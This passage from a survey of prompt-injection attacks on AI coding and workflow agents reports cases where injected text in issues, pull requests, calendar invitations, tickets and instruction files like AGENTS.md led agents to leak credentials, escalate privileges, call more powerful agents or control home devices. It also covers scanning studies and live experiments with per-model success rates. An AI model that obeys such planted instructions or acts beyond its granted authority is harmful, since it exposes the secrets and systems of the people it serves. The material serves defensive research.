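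Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Daelman writes that at least five Fortune 500 companies are "impacted", but also that only some workflows have confirmed exploit paths and that some attacks require a collaborator's permissions. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reports that Aikido published "simple commands" that override the default protections of Claude Code and Codex. These are settings that only a project's maintainers can turn on. By default, both tools run only when someone with write permission triggers them, and Codex has a second protection that the maintainers would also have to weaken.

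In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called Comment and Control, which he had developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how it worked against three products:

- Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed changes for security flaws. Instructions in a pull request's title led it to run commands, collect credentials and report them as a security finding or in the workflow's log.
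- Google's Gemini CLI Action performs routine coding tasks. An issue's title and comments led it to disclose an API key.
- GitHub's Copilot Agent followed instructions in a hidden comment and got past the filters and firewall that should have kept it from secrets. Someone first had to assign the issue to Copilot.

In the first case, the stolen credentials were leaked in the model's verdict. Software that checks only a finding's format would have passed them along. In the third case, the person assigning the issue would not have seen the hidden text.

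All three vendors confirmed the findings, but their responses were limited. Google added warnings to the agent's prompt and left its tools unchanged. Anthropic rated the flaw critical and blocked one tool, but the agent kept other tools that a security review doesn't need. GitHub classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. Guan believes the attack on Anthropic's product would still work with different wording, but he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

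GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub integration did not check whether the account that triggered it belonged to a human. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that the integration could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted GitHub content.

The strongest disclosure of this kind came in August 2026 at the security conference Black Hat. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the company Novee found that a single issue could compromise automated workflows in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories. These repositories used the default configurations, so the vendors could not attribute the flaws to careless customers. The researchers ran code and read credentials on a machine that Anthropic managed, and Anthropic issued several patches before the disclosure process ended. Google rated its flaw 10.0, the maximum on the standard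 severity scale, and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs without a person present. This change went well beyond the extra prompts that Guan had described in April, and Google accepted that it would break some existing set-ups.

OpenAI's flaw involved AGENTS.md, a file where developers write standing instructions for coding agents. Codex could write to this file during one stage of a workflow and read it during the next. An outsider who influenced the first stage could leave instructions that later stages would treat as the project's own. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as an untrusted input. Other organisations with a similar workflow have to make the same change themselves. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports an attack through another guidance file, llms.txt,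 which websites provide for AI systems.

Coding agents can also encounter injected text while they search for vulnerabilities. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, built a working exploit against Claude Code and Codex in that role, using several models from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes an attack on the same two tools that needs no unusual configuration and works if the victim runs either tool in its standard automated review mode on code containing the attacker's instructions. A rule against exposing agents to untrusted text is hard to apply here, because a security reviewer must read code that may be hostile.

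### When one agent can call another

Limiting an agent's tools does not help much if it can ask a more powerful agent to act. ServiceNow sells software that many companies use to handle support tickets, and its Now Assist feature adds AI agents. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, tested these agents in 2025. He created a user account that could open tickets but not read anyone else's, and used it to write a ticket containing instructions. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent could only read and summarise tickets, so it called on a second agent that could edit records. The second agent copied the text of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, where he could read it.

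The agents had the administrator's permissions because Now Assist agents normally act with the permissions of whoever starts the conversation, regardless of who wrote the text they read. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give an attacker's account the administrator role and to email record contents to an outside address.

Default settings made this possible, because agents that a company deploys to the same chat interface automatically join one team and can find each other. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under those defaults. ServiceNow also said the behaviour was intended and changed only its documentation. Customers who want to prevent such attacks have to separate their agents into teams by task, or require a user to approve each use of a tool that changes records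 or sends email. According to Costello, the attacks succeed only when tools run without such approval, which assumes that the user would recognise a bad action when asked to approve it.

Costello's article recommends AgentGuard, a product he built for AppOmni's customers. AppOmni (2025) announced it on 19 November, the same month the finding became public. Costello therefore has a clear commercial interest, but this does not undermine the test, because ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour. He does not say how many companies combine the default settings with agents that can do serious damage.

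*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, August 2026) described a similar chain in the repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. A triage agent read pull requests from the public and could label or comment on them. A more powerful agent responded only to trusted people, who called it by starting a comment with its name. The triage agent posted from a user account with collaborator status, so if an outsider could get it to start a comment with the other agent's name, the check on who was calling would pass.

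Lisichkin, who works for Pillar Security, built a replica of the project to test this. The model ignored his first attempts, apparently because it had been instructed to follow the project's contribution guidelines. He succeeded by presenting the call as a step the guidelines required. This started the more powerful agent, whose command-line tools were unrestricted, so he could take its access token. Another researcher had already shown that the injection worked on the real repository by making the triage agent print text of their choosing, but Lisichkin showed the hand-off between agents only in his replica.

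The stolen token allowed an attacker to edit other people's comments, change labels and submit reviews under the name of GitHub's automation account, but not to change the project's code. In his replica, Lisichkin used these permissions to fake the history of a malicious pull request, so that a maintainer appeared to have requested an automated review and the reviewer appeared to have approved the change. Google declined to pay a reward because a maintainer would still have had to merge the pull request, although that maintainer would have relied on evidence written by the attacker.

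Within days of that discovery, the project's maintainers added two more agents with the same weakness. One analysed issues from outsiders, and the other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted person asked for it in a comment. The first agent could post that comment. A filter allowed the second agent to run only two programs, but one of them can launch other programs, and the filter did not cover the agent's tools for writing files. Lisichkin demonstrated a chain from a public issue to the theft of the bot account's token. He acknowledges that public information does not show whether this token could have been used to change the main code directly. Google said that any code would have gone through another internal review before reaching its own codebase. The maintainers had removed the affected workflows by 2 July.

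Pillar calls this the first practical case of exploiting one agent through another in a real production system. AppOmni had published its ServiceNow finding nine months earlier, so the claim holds only if "production system" is defined narrowly.

### Opening windows with a calendar invitation

Manipulated judgments can also affect physical devices. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested Google's Gemini assistant on their own accounts by sending a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming events. When the user later thanked it, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. The attacker needed to know the user's email address and get the invitation into the user's calendar. Getting it there depends on the user's settings and is easier for someone the user already knows.

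The delay before the action helped the attack get around a safeguard. Gemini uses a central model to coordinate specialised agents for email, calendars, home devices and other services. Google did not allow the calendar agent to call the home agent directly, and it kept each agent's context separate. But the calendar agent returned its output, including the invitation's title, to the central model. The central model was allowed to call the home agent, and it did so when the user sent their next message. The action used the access to their home that the user had given Gemini.

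On Android phones, the same method could launch other apps. The researchers got Gemini to start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user and to open a web page that revealed the user's approximate location. They also got it to send meeting titles and the subject of an email to an outside server.

The paper rates the risk of 14 outcomes with a method adapted from a car cybersecurity standard. The impact of each outcome is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as the equipment and expertise an attacker needs. A matrix combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

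| Outcome | Rating without new defences | Rating with the proposed defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, a self-spreading worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Offensive content, switching on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
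| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

The paper says 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, although its list gives 10 of 14, or 71%. The researchers infer the worm and phishing outcomes from what they had already shown and take the disinformation outcome from someone else's earlier demonstration, so not every row reflects a new test.

The ratings in the last column depend on Nassi and colleagues' assumption that defeating the defences would require a cluster of graphics processors, doctoral-level knowledge of AI, details of how the defences work and months of preparation. On that assumption, the six scores average 7/6, or about 1.17, which falls within the paper's "unlikely" range of 0.6 up to 1.2. One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and return the most serious outcomes to a high rating. Lisichkin needed none of those resources to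 get past a resistant model; he reworded his request to fit its guidelines. The assumption is therefore doubtful for defences that depend on recognising hostile text. It is more plausible for a rule that forbids Gemini from starting other agents after it has read external data, because that rule applies however the data is worded.

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although they had worked on its live products, and described a high-priority effort to address them. It added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect injections. Google tested these defences internally. The ratings in the table assume a different set of defences, so they do not measure how well Google's work.

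### Which fixes removed the path

The main cases differ in their final action but have much in common otherwise.

| Case | Who could write the input | Whose authority the action used | What the vendor changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antivirus | Anyone whose text the server stored | The antivirus program's | Microsoft released two fixes |
| EchoLeak | Anyone who could email an employee | The employee's | Closed the channel for sending data |
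| ForcedLeak | Anyone who could fill in a web form | The agent's | Enforced a list of trusted addresses |
| PromptPwnd | Anyone who could open an issue | The workflow's | Fixed the workflow |
| Comment and Control | Anyone who could open an issue or pull request, or comment on one | The workflow's | Added prompts (Google), barred one tool (Anthropic) |
| ServiceNow | A user who could open tickets | The administrator's | Clarified the documentation |
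| Agent Development Kit | Anyone who could open an issue or pull request | The bot account's | Removed the affected workflows |
| Gemini | Anyone who could send an invitation | The user's | Added confirmations, address checks and classifiers |

In every case, someone with little or no authority could write text that a more privileged program would read. Most of the attacks also used an output that the system needed for legitimate purposes, such as an image in an answer, an edit to an issue or a security finding, so blocking obviously suspicious behaviour would not have stopped them.

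Several safeguards failed because they approved a confused deputy, something that could act on another party's behalf. Microsoft's list of approved sites included a service that fetched other sites, and Salesforce's included a domain that anyone could buy. Google's repository trusted a bot account that repeated input from strangers, and later allowed a program that could launch other programs.

The demonstrations differ in how much of the real system they covered. Nassi and colleagues attacked Google's live service, so their attack succeeded despite whatever hidden defences Google had at the time. Daelman and Lisichkin worked with copies, which may lack protections that outsiders cannot see. Google has referred to one such protection, an internal review, but nobody outside the company can check how reliably it would have caught an attack.

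The most dependable fixes removed either the outsider's influence or the authority it reached. Google did this by removing the workflows in its Agent Development Kit repository, but lost the automation. OpenAI kept the automation and separated the workflow stages, which broke the link that carried instructions from one stage to the next. Salesforce's trusted addresses restrict where data can go however an attacker words the request, but they do not prevent the agent from misjudging it. The prompts Google added in response to Comment and Control were the weakest fix. Anthropic's ban on one tool was only slightly stronger, since an attacker could look for another tool that did the same job.

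Confirmations fall in between, because they work only if software can tell that a person really acted. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could forge a click in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and start one of its nine built-in tasks. Claude would then read the user's email, documents or calendar as if the user had asked (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high by default, and as critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, because the reading would then happen silently.

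Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers, but many GitHub projects choose which version of an agent they run, so a fix protects them only once they update. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the three vendors in Comment and Control published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw. A maintainer who relied on such notices to decide when to update would have had no warning that an older version could expose the project's credentials.

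## Surveys of deployed workflows and published advisories

Researchers have to examine thousands of workflows to learn how many share the weaknesses demonstrated so far, too many to attack one at a time. Wang and colleagues published the most detailed survey of this kind in May 2026. They examined 13,392 GitHub workflows that use AI and found 496 (3.7%) in which a stranger's text could lead to an automatic action with no effective check in between.

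### How taint analysis follows a stranger's text

The survey used taint analysis, which programmers have long used to find where untrusted data can end up. An analysis program marks data from untrusted sources as tainted and follows it through the code, often without running it. Anything the code computes from tainted data also becomes tainted. If a program copies a visitor's name into a greeting, the greeting is tainted.

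The analyst has to define three things:

- A *source* is a place where untrusted data enters, such as an issue's title, a comment or the name of a branch.
- A *sink* is an operation through which tainted data can do harm. Wang and colleagues used two kinds: the prompt of an agent that has tools, and a later operation that changes something, for instance by labelling an issue or uploading code.
- A guard cancels a path if it keeps outsiders from setting off the run. A condition that only maintainers can start the workflow counts, but a list of permitted users that admits everyone does not.

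An analyser cannot trace data through a model as it does through ordinary code, so Wang and colleagues simply treat the model's whole output as tainted if the prompt is tainted.

Applied to the issue-labelling workflow from OpenAI's Codex repository, the analysis runs as follows:

1. The issue's title and body are sources, because anyone can write them.
2. The workflow copies them into Codex's prompt. Codex has tools, so its prompt is a sink, and the analyser records a prompt-to-agent path.
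3. Under the rule for model output, the list of labels that Codex returns is tainted.
4. The first job hands the list to the second, where a script passes each label to a command that edits the issue. That command is also a sink, so the analyser records a prompt-to-script path.
5. The workflow has a setting for who can trigger Codex, but it admits everyone. Neither path has an effective guard, so the analyser reports both.

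### From 13,392 workflows to 496

| Stage | Workflows |
| --- | --- |
| Use an AI action | 13,392 |
| Contain a tainted path | 881 |
| Have a guard that blocks the path | 362 |
| Reported by the analyser as vulnerable | 519 |
| Confirmed by manual review | 496 |

Of the 496 confirmed cases, 419 have a prompt-to-script path, 103 have a prompt-to-agent path, and 26 of these have both. In 429 cases, the outsider's text comes from the title or body of an issue. Wang and colleagues also sorted the cases by what an attacker could achieve, and many fit more than one category.

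| Effect | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing something on GitHub, such as a label or comment | 391 | 79% |
| Running a command or tool | 307 | 62% |
| Writing files | 81 | 16% |
| Sending data over the network | 4 | 0.8% |

These categories are a poor guide to severity. A forged label and a forged approval fall in the same category because both change something on GitHub. The count for commands and tools probably also includes both agents with an open command line, which an attacker could use for almost anything, and scripts that run one fixed command on the model's answer.

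Prompt-to-script is the most common path almost entirely because of GitHub's ai-inference action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. The action gives the model no tools, so the 393 confirmed cases that use it must all be prompt-to-script. The other 103 cases use agents, and all of them have a prompt-to-agent path. The count of 419 prompt-to-script cases therefore reflects how people use ai-inference more than a general tendency in AI workflows.

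Many of the reported workflows were copied from the same GitHub starter template, which has a model summarise each new issue and posts the summary as a comment. Until late February 2026, the template inserted the summary directly into a command line, where part of it could run as a command. GitHub corrected the template, but the correction did not reach existing copies, and 93 of the 519 reported workflows still used the old version.

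Google's official example for Gemini CLI had a subtler flaw. Its model read a batch of issues and returned each issue's number with the labels to apply. The script checked the labels but not whether the numbers belonged to the batch, so text in one issue could change the labels on another. A fixed list of permitted labels does not prevent this, because the model also chooses which issues get them. More than 100 workflows had adopted the example or a close variant. Google corrected its own copy after Wang and colleagues reported the flaw.

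### Who can set off the model

Most workflows call a model through a reusable action, a component that someone else has published. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 actions that GitHub's marketplace or their own searches had classed as AI-related, and found that 301 did not use a language model. Of the remaining 732, only 21 (under 3%) let a workflow's author control which users can invoke the model.

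Workflow authors can add their own checks, but they seldom do. Of the 881 workflows with a tainted path, 335 had an effective guard from the action and 56 had one the author had added (29 had both). The differences between individual actions are large.

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share | Control over who can invoke it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ai-inference (GitHub) | 795 | 393 | 49% | No |
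| run-gemini-cli (Google) | 244 | 31 | 13% | No |
| claude-code-base-action (Anthropic) | 227 | 20 | 9% | No |
| codex-action (OpenAI) | 492 | 14 | 3% | Yes |
| claude-code-action (Anthropic) | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |

The two actions with a control have by far the lowest shares, and both exclude people without write permission by default. This is good evidence that safe defaults protect more projects than advice to workflow authors does, though the comparison is not controlled, because the actions serve different purposes and many ai-inference workflows exist to summarise what strangers write. The share for claude-code-action may also be too low. The analyser checks the workflow file for outsiders' text being passed into a prompt, so it misses cases where the agent fetches an issue itself during the run.

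A later survey, *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026), gives a more favourable picture of guards. It covers 9,265 current workflows, collected in October 2026 from active repositories with at least 300 commits. Among those that start when someone posts an issue or comment, 85% restrict who can trigger them. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, only 41% of workflows with a tainted path had an effective guard.

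The two figures describe different populations. Workflows in which a stranger's text cannot reach a sink count towards the 85% but not the 41%. Projects with 300 commits are also likely to have more careful maintainers than average. Ogenrwot and colleagues excluded general-purpose AI actions, which probably include ai-inference, from their analysis. They detected the restrictions automatically and caution that the result is not a definitive security assessment.

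The same workflows do worse on least privilege. Only 19% of those that start from an issue or comment specify their access token's permissions, and the rest use the default set by the repository or its owner. Another 327 workflows use a trigger that can expose a repository's secrets to changes proposed from outside, and only 55% of them restrict who can activate it.

### Why other scanners found no prompt-to-script cases

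Wang and colleagues ran four existing tools on the same 13,392 workflows. Each raised between 831 and 2,079 alerts but caught only 66 to 78 of the 496 confirmed cases, none of them through a prompt-to-script path. Two of the tools, an open-source prompt injection scanner and a set of rules from Aikido Security, mainly look for risky patterns such as an issue's text inside a prompt. The other two, Argus and GitHub's CodeQL, are taint analysers, which can follow data through a workflow. However, they have no rule connecting a model's output to its prompt, so they stop tracking the data when it reaches the model.

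The test's design made this result inevitable. Wang and colleagues configured Argus and CodeQL with the prompts to treat as sinks but did not add the rule for model output, because it was their own contribution. When they switched that rule off in their own analyser, it found no prompt-to-script cases either, and its total fell from 496 to 103. The comparison shows which feature the older tools lack, but it measures their general quality poorly. All 496 cases came from the new analyser's own reports, so no other tool could have scored higher.

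The researchers checked for cases their analyser had missed by reviewing 400 alerts that only the other tools had raised, and found 13 real vulnerabilities. If the same rate held across all of those tools' remaining alerts, the analyser would have missed up to about 190 workflows, or fewer if several tools flagged the same ones. A maintainer who gets a clean result from one of the four older tools still does not know whether a script relies on the output of a model that strangers can influence.

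### How maintainers responded

Of the 496 cases, 153 were already publicly known but unfixed, and the other 343 were new. Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of the new cases, all in repositories with at least one star (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) or one successful workflow run. In 102 of these, the project offered no private way to report a flaw, so the researchers asked for one without giving details. They formally reported the remaining 85.

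Maintainers had responded in 26 cases by publication, and had accepted or fixed 24. OpenAI and Google acknowledged the other two, including the labelling workflow in the Codex repository. Nearly all the maintainers who answered agreed that the problem was real, but they are a small and probably favourable sample, because someone who disagrees with an unsolicited report or has abandoned the project may not reply.

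### What the count of 496 leaves open

In this survey, "confirmed" means that people read a workflow and judged that an outsider could exploit it, without necessarily carrying out the attack. Only live runs can show whether the attack would work. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports such runs for a handful of workflows in temporary repositories.

The rule for model output also raises false alarms, and two studies give an idea of how many. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, compared it with a finer method that judges, for each input to a prompt, whether its content survives in the output. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall R (the share of real flows that the method finds):

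F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The blunt rule had an F1 score of 47.5%, and the finer method had 81.7%. The blunt rule should find every real flow, which would give it 100% recall. Its precision would then be about 31%, so roughly two in three of its alarms would have been false.

The error looks much smaller in individual calls to a model. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12–14% of the inputs that open-source programs place in prompts never reach the output, because the model ignores them, cannot use them or refuses the request. But both studies drew mostly on ordinary inputs, and an attacker writes text to make the model act on it. A model may ignore an ordinary bug report and still obey an instruction in the same field. The blunt rule is therefore probably more accurate under attack than these figures suggest, though neither study measured by how much.

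Many of the affected projects are very small. The priority list included every new case in a repository with a star or a successful run, which implies that the other 156 had neither. Attacking a workflow that has never run successfully, in a project with no stars, would rarely be worth the effort. Even among the 26 workflows whose maintainers responded, 12 belong to repositories with fewer than 20 stars. The 440 affected repositories have 421,098 stars in total, but Codex alone accounts for about 18% of them.

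*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,174 GitHub workflows that an outsider could hijack, more than eight times the count above. Its definition includes workflows that a maintainer starts after an outsider has posted the text, which may explain part of the difference.

These counts also go out of date quickly. Ogenrwot and colleagues found current agent workflows in about 2.3% of the active repositories they searched, but 7.9% of repositories less than a year old had at least one, past or present. They estimate that 44% of repositories that adopt such workflows have none a year later. None of these surveys covers private repositories, where companies keep most of their automation. Workflows there may be safer because strangers cannot open issues, or more dangerous because the workflows handle payments and customer records.

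### How often outsiders try

A vulnerable workflow does no harm until someone attacks it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) provides the closest thing to a count of attempted attacks on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI, which GitHub does not display to people but an agent receives. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items.

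In eight of the 43 attacks, the attacker tried to forge an agent's verdict, for example to get an issue through triage. In another 19 the attacker tried to steal secrets, and in the other 16 to make the agent do something else that benefited the attacker. The attackers chose their targets deliberately. Twenty-four attacks addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and 19 were aimed at repositories of six technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The average rate therefore understates the risk to a prominent project with a public triage bot.

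The count of 43 is also a minimum, because the search left out instructions in visible text, such as the issue titles that Cline's bot read. Before June 2026, the search also depended on an archive with patchy coverage, which by August held only about 2% of new issues. Automatic classification could not replace reading the items. The researchers confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that a model had labelled as attacks, and they found the other 11 among items that the model had put in a different category.

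Nakibly and Babo also found 178 projects that use hidden notes to coordinate their own agents. In ten of these projects, 47 notes record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can write a similar note. If software acts on such notes without checking who wrote them, an outsider can supply the judgment directly, without misleading a model. The researchers did not check whether the software verifies who wrote the notes, and they saw no attack that copied a genuine note.

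### What published advisories add

A security advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw in a software package and the versions it affects. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools. They excluded 35 on packages that had little to do with language models. Two people independently labeled a random 100 of the rest using a list of ten risks in language model applications from OWASP, a software security foundation. An advisory could have more than one label.

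| Risk | Advisories out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Weaknesses in third-party components | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Uncontrolled use of resources | 17 |
| Unsafe handling of model output | 12 |
| Poisoned data or models | 7 |
| Weaknesses in stored embeddings | 1 |

Excessive agency means giving a model more autonomy or permissions than is safe. In a sample this size, chance alone could move the shares for excessive agency and prompt injection by about six percentage points either way.

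Ten of the 12 advisories on unsafe output handling also involved prompt injection, and seven of those ten also involved excessive agency. These seven describe the full chain from a manipulated judgment to a harmful action.

Shifat and colleagues found that the most common weaknesses were old ones, such as letting untrusted input run as code or commands, and they found no new class of coding flaw. Ordinary remedies, such as keeping untrusted data out of command lines, therefore still prevent much of the damage after a model has been fooled.

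The 18% is a share of published flaws in packages, so it cannot be used to estimate how often deployed systems are open to prompt injection. Advisories classify flaws using an established catalogue of weaknesses that covers faulty code better than faulty design. They have no field for whether a model was involved, so the researchers had to read them to find out. A support bot that pays a refund on the basis of a false claim may contain no faulty line of code, and nobody would normally publish an advisory about it.

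### Automation outside GitHub

The best evidence from outside software development concerns n8n, a platform where people connect email, databases, chat and other services by arranging blocks on a screen. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) analysed 6,003 public n8n templates that use language models and traced each model's output for up to six further steps.

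| What happens to the model's output | Templates | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches an external action directly | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| Reaches an external action through workflow logic | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Passes a human checkpoint before an external action | 167 | 2.8% |
| Reaches no external action | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| Could not be traced | 372 | 6.2% |

In about 68% of the templates, a model's output can reach an external action and the researchers detected no human checkpoint. Workflow logic often just carries out the model's judgment. For example, if a model labels an email "urgent" and the next block sends urgent emails to a manager, that block acts on the label without checking it. Other blocks do check the output, mostly for errors of form. Tang and colleagues describe an invoice template that repairs badly formatted answers, looks for duplicates and compares the result with existing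 records. It refers ambiguous cases to a person, but a plausible wrong amount could pass every automatic check.

The 2.8% could be too high or too low. A template counts as having a human checkpoint if any of its paths has one, even if another path reaches an action unreviewed. But the researchers recognised a checkpoint only by specific signs, such as an approval block or the phrase "wait for approval". One of their examples saves email replies as drafts, which a person then has to send, but it contains no approval block.

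Tang and colleagues also did not check whether an outsider could write the input, so the 68% is not a count of vulnerable systems. For example, a template that summarises its owner's notes every morning has the same structure as one that answers strangers' emails. Fendley and colleagues did look for ways an outsider could get in, and they report only eight n8n templates that an attacker could hijack.

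People publish templates as examples for others to adapt. A company may add an approval step before using one with real customers, or may run it unchanged. No survey has examined enough private workflows to establish which is more common.

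## Experiments that follow injected text to an action

Surveys can count the workflows an attacker could reach, but only experiments show how often an attack on one succeeds. Their success rates are easy to confuse because they measure different stages. The model has to read the injected text and comply with it, usually by proposing an action. The surrounding software then has to execute that action, and the action has to do harm. For a single attempt, the probability of harm is a product:

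P(harm) = P(read) × P(comply | read) × P(execute | comply) × P(harm | execute)

Suppose a model complies with 20% of the injected instructions it reads, and the surrounding software blocks 90% of the resulting actions. One researcher could report a rate of 20% by counting compliance, while another could report 2% by counting completed actions. Most experiments measure only compliance, because researchers cannot safely let harmful actions run on systems that other people use.

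### Live attacks in disposable repositories

Isbarov and colleagues followed injected text further by attacking only repositories they had created. For each run, their GitInject software creates a public repository, installs a real workflow and its secrets, and submits an issue or proposed change containing the injected text. GitHub then runs the workflow as it would for any project. GitInject looks for effects in the repository, such as a comment containing a credential, which is a check that injected text cannot fool. It then deletes everything. When an attack aimed to change a review's verdict, a model scored the review and the researchers read every decision themselves.

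They tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applies to every workflow, so there were 23 combinations, and 15 of them worked with at least one model.

| Attacker's aim | Combinations tried | Combinations that worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Change a review's verdict | 6 | 5 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
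| Run up the owner's bill | 4 | 4 |

In one of the successful thefts, OpenAI's Codex agent, running the small model GPT-4o mini, posted the workflow's access token in a public comment. Cline's agent, also running GPT-4o mini, replied to a stranger's issue with a list of the owner's private repositories.

The billing attack is an exception to the formula above because the owner pays even if the model refuses. With Claude Opus 4.7, an oversized contribution cost $1.11 in model charges when the model complied and $0.32 when it did not.

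The researchers used the providers' published configurations, except that they switched Google's workflow to a trigger that makes a repository's secrets available when outsiders propose changes. Google documents this option with a security warning, and the finding that a Gemini key could be stolen applies to projects that have chosen it.

### The same instruction in two places

An outsider who proposes a change to a project can put instructions in the change's description, which the model reads as part of its task. The change can also add an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md for Codex or its equivalents CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. To review the change, the workflow copies the contributor's version of the project, including that file, onto its machine. The agent's software then loads the file as if its instructions came from the project's owner, before the model has read anything else and before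 any maintainer has accepted the change.

| Model | Attacks through a description or issue that worked | Attacks through an instruction file that worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
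| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The table leaves out the billing attack. Of the nine models, six resisted every instruction in a description or issue, but seven obeyed the instructions in both files. Isbarov and colleagues also delivered identical instructions through a description and through a file, so wording does not explain the difference. In 10 of 14 comparisons among the seven models that obeyed a file, the instruction worked from the file but failed from the description. For example, with all three Gemini models, an instruction to disclose a Gemini key succeeded in every run from the file and failed in every run from the description.

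A model's learned distrust of strangers' text helps little if the software presents that text as the owner's. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 still resisted both files, where older models from the same companies had obeyed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the test, obeyed both, so a maintainer cannot count on the next release to stop this attack.

Each model faced each attack five times, and on GitHub the result was always five successes or none, but five runs leave wide uncertainty. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives an upper 95% limit of z²/(n + z²) after no successes in n runs, where z is 1.96. An attack that failed all five times could therefore have a true success rate as high as 43.4%, and one that worked all five times could have a rate as low as 56.6%. Getting the upper limit below 5% would take 73 runs without a success.

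The researchers checked whether their results depended on exact wording by having a model rewrite two of the attacks ten times each. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, every rewritten file worked and every rewritten description failed. The rewrites were paraphrases, so they did not test different approaches.

The two file attacks also worked in all five runs on GitLab, a rival of GitHub, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in workflows Isbarov and colleagues wrote around Claude Code. Descriptions failed on GitLab as they had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face a description was enough to steal a token in all five runs. The researchers suspect that the agent there treats the description and the owner's instructions alike, but they did not confirm this.

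### Why the surrounding system decides the outcome

Most agent benchmarks simulate the tools, so when a model issues a command, the test software generates a plausible result instead of running it. Isbarov and colleagues compared three such simulators with live runs on 69 attack channels, each a combination of an attack, a model and a task. In the live runs, 14 channels succeeded and 55 failed.

| Simulator | Successful attacks missed | False alarms | Agreement with live runs |
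| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live results on 79.7% of the channels, more often than AgentDojo did, although they detected nothing. A simulator that always predicted failure would get the same score, because 55 of the 69 channels failed.

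The attacks that the simulator missed exploited things that exist only on a real machine. For example, GitHub's standard step for copying a project onto the machine saves the workflow's access token in a local file. When an injected instruction led a model to read that file, the live machine returned a working token, but the simulated one returned nothing, so the simulator recorded the attack as a failure even though the model had complied.

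The false alarms, by contrast, came from a simulator that lacked the live machine's sandbox, which hides some credentials from the agent's commands and blocks connections to outside servers. The simulator recorded a success as soon as the model tried to read those credentials or connect to an outside server.

Platform rules can also stop an attack before the model is involved. One candidate attack targeted a workflow in which Claude repairs failing tests. When the researchers ran the attack from the owner's account, Claude moved the marker for a published version onto unreviewed code in all five runs. From an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because when a change comes from someone else's copy of the project, GitHub omits information that the workflow requires. The researchers dropped the attack, although it would have appeared severe in a simulator.

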